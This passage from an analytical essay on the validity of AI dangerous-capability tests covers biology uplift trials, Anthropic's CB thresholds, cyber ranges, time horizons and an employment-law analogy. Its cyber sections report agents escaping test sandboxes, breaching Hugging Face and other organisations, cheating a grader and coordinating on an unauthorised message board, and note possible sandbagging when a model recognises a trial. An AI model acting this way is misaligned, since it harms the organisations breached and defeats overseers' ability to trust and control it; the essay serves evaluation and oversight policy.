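| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, participants who met the attendance requirement | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated after the trial | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

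The group with models did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the result is very imprecise because there were only nine successes in total. By a simple calculation, the difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −9 to +6. A hypothetical regulator who accepted at most 2 points of uplift, as in the earlier risk-modelling example, couldn't conclude from this trial that the models were within that limit.

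The researchers had expected far more people to complete the core sequence, assuming rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A new trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

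The 1.42 estimate comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues built after the trial to combine evidence from all five tasks. They estimate an 85.5% probability that access to AI models helps on a typical task of this kind, though the interval around 1.42 includes no effect and somewhat worse performance. Multiplying 1.42 by itself three times is not a sound way to estimate the effect on the core sequence, because the same statistical model estimates that effect at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

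Other results also suggest some benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. A developer could fairly cite the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory within eight weeks, but not as evidence that the models gave no help.

### What one trial can show about a test

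Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could switch freely between models, so the trial gives one result for the whole group of models. Criterion evidence for the VCT would require separate laboratory results for several models with different scores. If laboratory success rose steadily across models scoring 20%, 40% and 50%, the test would be useful for predicting danger, even if the effect on novices was small. If success stayed the same across those models, a higher score would be little evidence of greater danger.

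Few other laboratory studies could supply the missing evidence. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people using OpenAI's o1 and the internet with people using only the internet, but it was too small to give a statistically significant result. Nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial with 2026 models.

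*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written and laboratory studies, and recommends reporting results separately for each group of users. A lone novice may gain information and still lack the skill to use it, while an organised group can pool skills and equipment. A state laboratory may gain proportionately less, but even a modest improvement could matter more there because the laboratory can already do so much.

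### How Anthropic decided on CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns novel ones. In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic generally treated its most capable models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The CB-1 finding is partly a precaution. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model probably crossed CB-1 because it could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts time. For the later Mythos 5, however, the newsletter *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop the weapons CB-1 covers. Anthropic also described "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities" for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same protections as Opus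 5. Anthropic did not need proof that novices would succeed in a laboratory to make any of these judgments.

Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic had already put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025, partly because the model notably helped people with written plans for acquiring biological weapons in a small trial. Opus 4 was also one of the models available in Hong and colleagues' trial. That trial's main result doesn't prove that the safeguards were unnecessary, since it can't exclude a moderate effect and the participants were not trying to make weapons.

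Expert judgement matters even more for CB-2. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that a Mythos model did better than 75% of human participants on a test of biological design, and better than 90% on the test's prediction component. In June 2026 Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2 as well.

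A high score on a design test doesn't establish whether a model meets the CB-2 threshold, which concerns everything a scarce expert contributes, including choosing a promising approach and noticing when it is failing. Anthropic's trials, which compare experts working with and without its models, come closer to measuring the hazard. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* objects that these trials are not standardised and that outsiders can't replicate them. It adds that a model might underperform if it recognises such a trial, which could explain a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's result.

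The definition of CB-2 also changed during the year. Before version 3.3 of the policy, the threshold focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers, as Anthropic believes Mythos 5 could, might have met the earlier definition but not the later one, even if its biology scores stayed the same.

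Other developers set their thresholds differently. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro reached the company's alert threshold for weapons but not its critical level, and that the company added precautionary safeguards anyway.

### Two readings of the gap

The difference between the written and laboratory results could mean that written tests overstate the danger. Zhang et al. and Hong et al. gave novices models of roughly the same generation, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and found a large effect on written tests but no clear effect on the main laboratory outcome. Experts write the VCT's questions in technical language, and a novice may not know how to ask such a question or recognise a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong answers on a task requiring specialised analysis. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful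 than any single model, perhaps because video shows a technique better than text does. Participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for that comparison.

On the other reading, the trial understates what current models and more skilled users could do. About 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, though images might have helped them find out why an experiment was failing. The group used general-purpose models without specialised biology tools and had eight weeks, whereas an attacker might have longer or start with more training. VCT scores also indicate that models have improved since the trial, but the relevance of that kind of test is disputed.

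Some features of the trial could have made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Participants also didn't need to hide what they were doing. These advantages applied to both groups, so they don't show whether the trial overstated or understated the extra help that models gave.

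The first reading has better support for novices using mid-2025 models, because the trial measured the outcome that the written tests were supposed to predict. The measurement was imprecise, and it is much weaker evidence about 2026 models. The trial provides almost no evidence about experts, so it can't support Anthropic's finding that a model falls short of CB-2.

Before seeing the trial's results, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of those without would complete the core sequence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Estimating catastrophic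 risk from even a large laboratory effect would therefore require further evidence.

Repeating the trial with newer models would be the most direct way to test both readings. The essay published by METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The essay identifies a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

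Under this schedule, some models would reach the public before anyone had tested them in a laboratory. The essay accepts that delay only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A developer can't withdraw a model's parameters after publishing them, so a laboratory trial would have to come before release to affect the decision.

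## Comparing cyber and autonomy scores with real events

In biology, researchers had to run a laboratory trial to get an outcome they could compare with test scores. In cybersecurity, models from OpenAI and Anthropic provided such outcomes without anyone planning it, when they broke into the systems of real organisations during tests in 2026. These breaches are imperfect criterion evidence because the tests were not designed to find out whether scores predict real attacks.

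### A simulated attack on a company network

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden text. Before April 2025, no model had solved an expert-level challenge. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each challenge tests one skill, and a real attack can need dozens of steps across many machines.

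The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, tests whether a model can put those steps together. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI then tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. But in 3 of 10 attempts the newer one also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial control systems that no model had finished before. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary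 office-network part of Cooling Tower, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI told the models to attack and gave them access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders or defensive software, and it did not penalize models for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

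Defenders could greatly reduce how often a model completes an attack. Suppose a model completes 60% of its attempts on an undefended network, and each of the 32 steps has a 2% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack. The completion rate falls to about 31%. With a 10% chance of an alert per step, the rate falls to about 2%. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulations.

In one of OpenAI's simulations, security software temporarily locks the agent out if it trips too many defences at once. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 failed this scenario, while GPT-5.5 and an August version of GPT-5.6 Sol solved it. However, OpenAI counts a scenario as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials, so a model that succeeds 4% of the time would have about a 48% chance of passing. Luck may explain some of the variation in another scenario, about getting past a firewall, which GPT-5.3 Codex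 solved, GPT-5.4 failed, GPT-5.5 solved and GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

### The breaches of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, an internal evaluation of whether they could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers it uses in its products to measure their full ability. The models escaped from a restricted test environment, reached the internet and searched for the test's solutions.

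OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) attributes the breach mainly to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data to a public page. Agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately also shared their discoveries on an improvised message board.

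The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request. Their analysis covers only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The unauthorised communication had begun in May, so outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI for information about what happened before 7 July.

Anthropic disclosed similar events on 30 July. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos, so models without the highest scores could also cause real breaches. How much more the breaches show depends on how well the three organisations had defended themselves.

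### What earlier scores had indicated

Shortly before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cyber capability but below Critical. The model solved 96.7% of a set of capture-the-flag challenges that OpenAI had chosen because they were hard for an earlier model. That score was above the indicative threshold for High, but when a model solves nearly every challenge, the test can't measure how much more it can do.

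OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

The only test OpenAI assigned to the Critical threshold was VulnLMP, in which a model tries to find flaws in widely used, hardened programs and turn them into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol worked on this for days and found credible flaws, but it didn't produce a complete working attack. OpenAI treated that failure as evidence against a Critical rating. Irregular, an outside tester, also found low success rates on challenges built from current, commonly used systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws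 that turned up.

VulnLMP covers the part of the definition about software flaws much better than the part about whole attacks. The model gets each program's source code and must produce a working attack on that program. In July, agents combined several weaknesses to attack a company, and OpenAI says they did so without source code. In Messick's terms, VulnLMP underrepresents the construct. A model could fail to break a modern browser and still get into a company whose systems have weaknesses that are easier to exploit.

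Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* that several safety specialists thought the breach met OpenAI's definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed but conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. That phrase applies only to the definition's criterion about software flaws. Under the alternative criterion, about whole attacks, OpenAI could instead argue that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold.

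On 6 August OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol and again rated it below Critical, because its measured capabilities resembled those of the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives this reason, but its cyber section does not mention the breach. OpenAI had some reason to wait, since it was still investigating and the research model had done most of the damage. But if the July rating was a false pass, the August rating repeated the mistake. The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models has the same weakness.

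### How much the breach shows about the tests

OpenAI reads the breach as confirming AISI's earlier finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can sustain long, complex cyber operations. It says the incident implies that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". The breach shows that success in simulated networks wasn't merely a product of artificial conditions. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, but only after the agents had reached the company's production systems.

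The breach is harder to use for judging GPT-5.6 Sol's own rating, because the published scores are for that model and the research model might have scored higher. The agents also had advantages that a single-agent test leaves out. OpenAI found that sharing discoveries and computing power took them well beyond what any one agent could probably have achieved alone, and that the agents mainly responsible had used very large amounts of reasoning.

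A single breach also doesn't give a success rate, and breaking into one company out of two attempted is much more alarming than one out of two hundred. To check whether a cyber score predicts real attacks, researchers would need results for several models with different scores against comparable targets. They could get these from authorised tests on real company networks instead of waiting for accidents.

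The ExploitGym score gave almost no sign that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had got it. The intrusion was the strongest evidence of cyber ability that the test produced, but it didn't improve the agents' scores.

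Logs of the agents' actions had contained warnings. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. A regulator that wants early warning of such events may therefore learn more from logs than from scores.

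### Ability and behaviour

A capability test usually tells a model to attack and measures whether it can. Whether a model attacks without being told to is a separate matter. For events like the July breach, a simple formula separates the two:

chance of a breach in one run = chance that the agent attempts one × chance that the attempt succeeds

If an agent attempts a breach in 1% of runs and succeeds in 30% of its attempts, 10,000 runs should produce about 30 breaches. If it attempts a breach in only 0.01% of runs, the expected number falls to 0.3, even though the agent is equally capable.

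Changes of that size seem possible. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. Agents also differed from one another in July, when some recognised that the others were attacking real systems and refused to join in.

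METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol focused on capabilities. The breach about two weeks later doesn't refute METR's conclusion about AI self-improvement, because METR wasn't predicting how the model would behave in a cyber test.

Capability is a better guide to the risk of deliberate misuse than how often a model attempts attacks on its own, since a criminal will tell it to attack. A regulator needs both measures to judge the risk of harm that nobody intends. SB 53 also covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, so a developer that relied on capability scores alone would leave out how often the model attempts them.

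Behaviour can also affect whether safeguards apply. In February OpenAI had argued that its framework required extra protection against misbehaviour during internal use only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. Johnson argued that the July models had now met the condition, because they had worked independently for days. The breach involved different models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong in February, but it does show that the protection a framework requires can depend heavily on a measure of autonomy.

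### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Time horizons are the best-known measure of autonomy, but they can no longer measure the strongest models precisely. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because few of its current tasks are that long, so it could report only a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

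The difficulty comes from the curve that METR fits to the results. If t is the length of a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is 32 hours if b is 2, 64 hours if b is 1, and 256 hours if b is 0.5. Evaluators can't estimate b well because they lack tasks long enough for the model to start failing often, and rerunning the existing tasks would not help much.

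AISI has the same problem with its shorter cyber tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under that limit, and the sixth every time without it. When there is no token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

AISI therefore keeps the small budget so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the latest ones can do. This is sensible for measuring a trend, but it is a poor way to decide whether a model is below a dangerous level. If a law required safeguards at a 24-hour horizon, neither organisation could reliably show that a leading model was below it. A rule-out design would then require the developer to add the safeguards, while a rule-in design would let it wait until someone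 wrote longer tasks.

New tasks take time to write and can quickly become too easy for models. OpenAI assembled its set of 63 capture-the-flag challenges after models had solved most of an older set, and GPT-5.6 Sol then saturated the new one.

### Software scores and real research

Coding benchmarks can also misstate ability because they mark answers incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix problems from real software projects and runs tests on each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct fixes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

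That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that repaired every program correctly but in ways the flawed tests rejected would score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembered the accepted repair could pass even a flawed test, so a score near 100% might be better evidence of memory than of skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The audit doesn't show what share of all 500 problems are flawed, because OpenAI examined problems that models had failed.

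Even correctly marked software tasks may not show whether an agent can do research. Long software tasks are an obvious proxy for the abilities covered by thresholds on automated AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on something closer to real research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

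Two cases can't establish how often agents fail at research, and the original researchers may have judged the results against how they would have done the work. Still, the outcome is what we would expect if software tests cover only part of the construct. A program can check whether code runs, but somebody has to judge whether an experiment answers the question and whether the answer is worth having. The result also supports METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, even though some ways of counting its cheating produced very long time horizons.

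Scores have so far overstated real-world results in research, as they did for novices in the laboratory, but in cybersecurity at least some of the scores that developers used to rule out danger have understated them. Feedback may be one reason for the difference. An agent that tries to enter a computer system quickly learns whether it has succeeded, so it can keep trying, and outside the test it may have more time and help than the evaluators allowed. An agent doing research may not know whether it has succeeded until an expert reads the result. If this explanation is right, a low cyber score needs a wider safety margin than a low research score, and a high score on software tasks needs further evidence before anyone treats it as proof that a model can do research.

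## How employment law decides whether a test is valid

American courts have judged the validity of hiring and promotion tests for more than fifty years, mainly under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It requires an employer to justify a test only if the test excludes one group much more often than another, which lawyers call disparate impact.

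### Griggs and the burden of proof

The doctrine began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1965. It then let Black workers transfer into those jobs, but it required anyone transferring to have a high school diploma or the national median score on two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. White employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to meet the requirements, according to Paretti's *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025).

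The company had not studied whether the tests predicted performance in its jobs. A vice-president testified that the company expected the tests to improve its workforce in general. The Court unanimously ruled for the workers without finding that the company intended to discriminate. It accepted that tests are useful, but held that they must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". The intelligence test may well have measured intelligence, but the Court objected to how the company used the scores. Kane later drew the same distinction in validity theory, between what a test measures and how its scores are used.

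In 1989 the Court moved the burden of persuasion on this point from employers to workers, and in 1991 Congress moved it back. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps a claim now follows. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice relates to the particular job and is "consistent with business necessity". If the employer proves this, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

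### How the Court took apart a validation study

After *Griggs*, employers began to commission studies to defend their tests. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court examined one of these studies in detail. Albemarle's paper mill in North Carolina had about 650 workers and required applicants for its skilled jobs to score 100 on the Beta Examination, a test of nonverbal intelligence, and 18 on either of two forms of the Wonderlic, a test of verbal ability. The company had taken the 18 from a national norm. Some white employees already in senior jobs could not pass.

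Four months before the trial, Albemarle hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the mill and designed a study for its managers to carry out. In ten groups of jobs, pairs of supervisors ranked workers against one another without knowing their test scores. The psychologist then calculated how closely the scores matched the rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1. These are five of the ten groups, with asterisks marking statistically significant results:

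| Job group | Workers | Beta | Wonderlic A | Wonderlic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caustic and lime kiln operators | 8 | 0.25 | 1.00* | 0.47 |
| Recovery and evaporator operators | 12 | 0.64* | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Paper mill stock room | 8 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wood yard chipper operators | 6 | 0.76* | −0.25 | 1.00* |
| Power plant operators | 12 | 0.34 | 0.75* | 0.66* |

Across all ten groups, 16 of the 30 correlations were significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. The tests probably measured something supervisors valued. The trial judge found them job-related, but the Supreme Court disagreed for four reasons.

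The results were inconsistent. The two Wonderlic forms were supposed to be interchangeable, yet among the chipper operators one correlated perfectly with the rankings and the other correlated negatively. Albemarle required both the Beta and the Wonderlic, but together they had a significant correlation in only two groups. The company also wanted to apply the results to jobs it had not studied. Federal guidelines allowed that only if those jobs did not differ significantly from the ones studied, but nobody had analysed what skills any of the jobs needed.

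The supervisors' rankings were a poor measure of performance. The company had asked supervisors which workers did "a better job", even when the workers held different jobs. The Court could not tell what standard each supervisor had in mind, or whether any two used the same one.

The study also covered mostly jobs near the top of each promotion ladder. A test that identifies good senior operators may not identify people who can do entry-level jobs, especially if workers learn most of the work on the job. The Court would accept evidence from senior jobs if most new workers reached them within a reasonable time, but the trial judge had made no finding about that.

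Finally, the workers in the study were experienced and almost all white (four of the 105 were Black), while the people taking the test were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

The Court held that Albemarle had not proved its tests job-related. It sent the case back to the trial court instead of ordering an immediate ban, noting that the guidelines allowed provisional use in limited circumstances during a new validation study. Justice Blackmun, who agreed with the outcome, worried that applying the guidelines too rigidly would push employers towards impossibly expensive studies or hiring by quota.

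### The Uniform Guidelines

In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, replaced earlier guidance with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. In a 2003 examination for fire lieutenants in New Haven, Connecticut, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%) and 6 of 19 Black candidates did (32%), so the second rate was 54% of the first. A ratio that low means the employer has to defend the test, but it doesn't show that the test is invalid.

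The Guidelines give employers three ways to do this:

- **Criterion evidence.** The employer shows with data that scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important parts of job performance. The performance measure has to be relevant to the job, and the workers studied should resemble the applicants as far as is feasible.
- **Content evidence.** The employer shows that the test is a representative sample of important work, as a typing test is for a typist. The Guidelines do not accept this route for broad traits such as intelligence, aptitude or judgement.
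- **Construct evidence.** The employer identifies a characteristic that matters for the job and shows that the test measures it. It also has to support the link between the characteristic and performance with criterion studies, so this route isn't a way around measuring performance.

All three normally start from a job analysis, which documents what the work consists of and which parts matter most. Under the Guidelines, the general reputation of a test or its publisher also cannot replace evidence.

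### Cut-off scores

A valid test can still have an unjustified cut-off. The Guidelines say that a cut-off should normally match the proficiency expected of an ordinary workforce. *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis*, a set of university notes, connects this requirement with Albemarle's score of 18.

In *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), a federal appeals court considered New York City's entrance examination for police officers. The court accepted that a city could validate such an examination by its content, but it rejected the way New York had used the scores. The city had chosen as many candidates as it needed and set the passing score so that the rest failed. It had also hired in rank order, although the examination couldn't reliably measure the tiny differences between many candidates. The court said an employer could base a passing score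 on a professional estimate of the ability the job requires, or at the very least on a natural break in the distribution of scores.

*Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999) set a stricter standard. Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. Almost 60% of men passed, compared with 12% of women. The appeals court held that a cut-off with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully, and sent the case back to the trial judge. The authority won in 2002 with evidence that people who made the cut-off met the standards for physical police work 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 5% to 20% for people who missed it.

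Other courts require less justification from employers when a bad hire could kill someone. In *Spurlock v. United Airlines* (1972), a case about the airline's requirements for flight officers, the court held that an employer's burden is lighter when the job demands great skill and hiring an unqualified person would put people at high risk.

### Throwing out the results

New Haven discarded the results of its 2003 promotion tests for firefighters and promoted nobody, because it feared that Black candidates would sue over the pass rates. The firefighters who would have been promoted sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four. It held that discarding the results because of the racial pattern was itself discrimination unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose a disparate-impact case.

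The pass rates alone did not supply that basis, because the city would have been liable only if the examinations were not job-related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative. The consultants who wrote the examinations had interviewed officers, observed them at work and surveyed others to find out what the jobs involved. The city had not asked them for the technical report its contract provided for. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that the examinations had serious flaws, including that the written part counted for a fixed 60% of the score because of a union contract rather than any study of the job.

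### The federal retreat in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this doctrine. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to stop using disparate-impact theory, and that September the EEOC planned to close almost all pending charges that relied on it alone, as Paretti reports. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that gives legal advice, concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race. It said selection procedures are presumptively job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. This standard is close to the defence the Court rejected in *Griggs*. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the Office also objected to the paperwork,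 which includes between 19 and 34 "essential" items depending on the type of study.

The Guidelines may soon be rescinded. *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that on 16 October the EEOC sent the White House, for review, a rule that would rescind their interpretive parts. Final action is projected for November, and the rule would take effect in January 2027. Federal personnel rules no longer refer to the Guidelines, and the Labor Department has removed its own version.

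None of this repeals Title VII. The opinion binds no court, *Griggs* and *Albemarle* remain Supreme Court precedent, and workers can still sue, as can some states under their own laws. Fourteen state attorneys general have issued joint guidance saying that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable. If the rescission takes effect, employers will lose their main official explanation of how to validate a test but will still have to meet the same legal burden. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair and critic of the retreat, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires applies equally to AI hiring tools.

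### What carries over to capability scores

Title VII does not cover a developer's tests of its own model, and none of these cases concerned AI, so the comparison here is only an analogy.

The most useful part of *Albemarle* is the requirement of evidence for the particular use. The mill had real correlations for some jobs and wanted to rely on them for others. A developer would do something similar if it cited the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested novices with mid-2025 models, to argue that a 2026 model gives experts no dangerous help. Following *Albemarle*, the developer would have to show that the differences in people and models don't matter, or call its evidence provisional and keep safeguards in place while it gathered more.

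The counterpart of a job analysis is a written analysis of the threat. Before choosing the tests, the developer would describe who the attackers are, what stages they have to complete, where they would fail without help and how much each stage matters. Signatories to the EU Code already need part of this analysis to follow its instruction to match the misuse actors in their risk scenarios. Without such an analysis, a developer that runs LAB-Bench because other companies run it is relying on the test's reputation. Red-teaming has the same weakness as the supervisors' rankings if each expert decides privately what counts as a useful answer to a weapon-maker.

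A developer's cut-off also needs its own justification, and *Lanning*'s standard applies almost word for word. An employer may not demand more than the minimum ability the job requires. Likewise, a developer should set its cut-off no higher than the minimum ability that would let an attacker succeed, because any model scoring between that minimum and a higher cut-off would wrongly pass. A developer that copied New York's method would instead set the cut-off just above the scores of however many models it wanted to release.

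A regulator could also use Title VII's third step. Even if a developer's test were defensible, an outside evaluator could point to another test of similar cost that identifies more of the dangerous models, and the developer would have to explain why it had not used that test.

*Ricci* rests on a ban on racial discrimination, so it applies only loosely here. It still suggests that a developer that discards a high score because the questions may have leaked should have evidence of the leak and a replacement test. OpenAI built such a replacement after Astra got a perfect score on a public cyber benchmark.

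### Where the comparison fails

An employer can hire people, wait a year and compare their test scores with their work, but no developer can make that comparison for a weapons test. This rules out criterion validation and weakens construct validation, which the Guidelines also tie to criterion studies. Content evidence remains most usable where the test is itself a sample of the harmful work. Breaking into a practice network is much closer to a real intrusion than answering virology questions is to making a weapon.

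Courts have sometimes accepted evidence that a test predicts an intermediate outcome. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed a verbal test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., because scores were related to performance in the training academy, without requiring proof that they predicted police work. Justice Brennan objected in dissent that the academy's exams were written, so a verbal test might predict them without predicting anything about policing. For biology, the obvious equivalent of academy performance is performance in a laboratory trial. Brennan's objection also applies to checking a written biology test against people's written protocols, but it is weaker for a trial in which participants must grow cells.

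Employers and AI developers also have different interests. An employer defends a test that excludes people. Rejected applicants know they were rejected, and a lawsuit can force the employer to produce its evidence. An employer with an invalid test also ends up with worse workers, so it has some reason to want a valid one. A developer relies on a test that clears its own product, which it can sell whether or not the test was valid. The people endangered by a false pass have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule to alert them.

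A legal duty to validate would therefore need a different starting point, most naturally the developer's decision to go without safeguards because of a low score. The developer would then carry the burden of proof, as the employer does, because it chose the test and holds the data. Blackmun's worry about expense also applies, since a developer that can't afford a validation study might prefer vague expert judgement to any test. *Spurlock* suggests limiting the expense by requiring little evidence for the test from a developer that adds safeguards after an uncertain result, and much more from one that removes or omits them.

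If a regulator used a score to keep a model off the market, the developer would be in the position of a rejected job applicant. It could fairly ask the regulator, as the paper mill's workers asked Albemarle, to show that the test measured what the decision required and that there was a reason for the cut-off.

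## How courts decide whether a forensic method is valid

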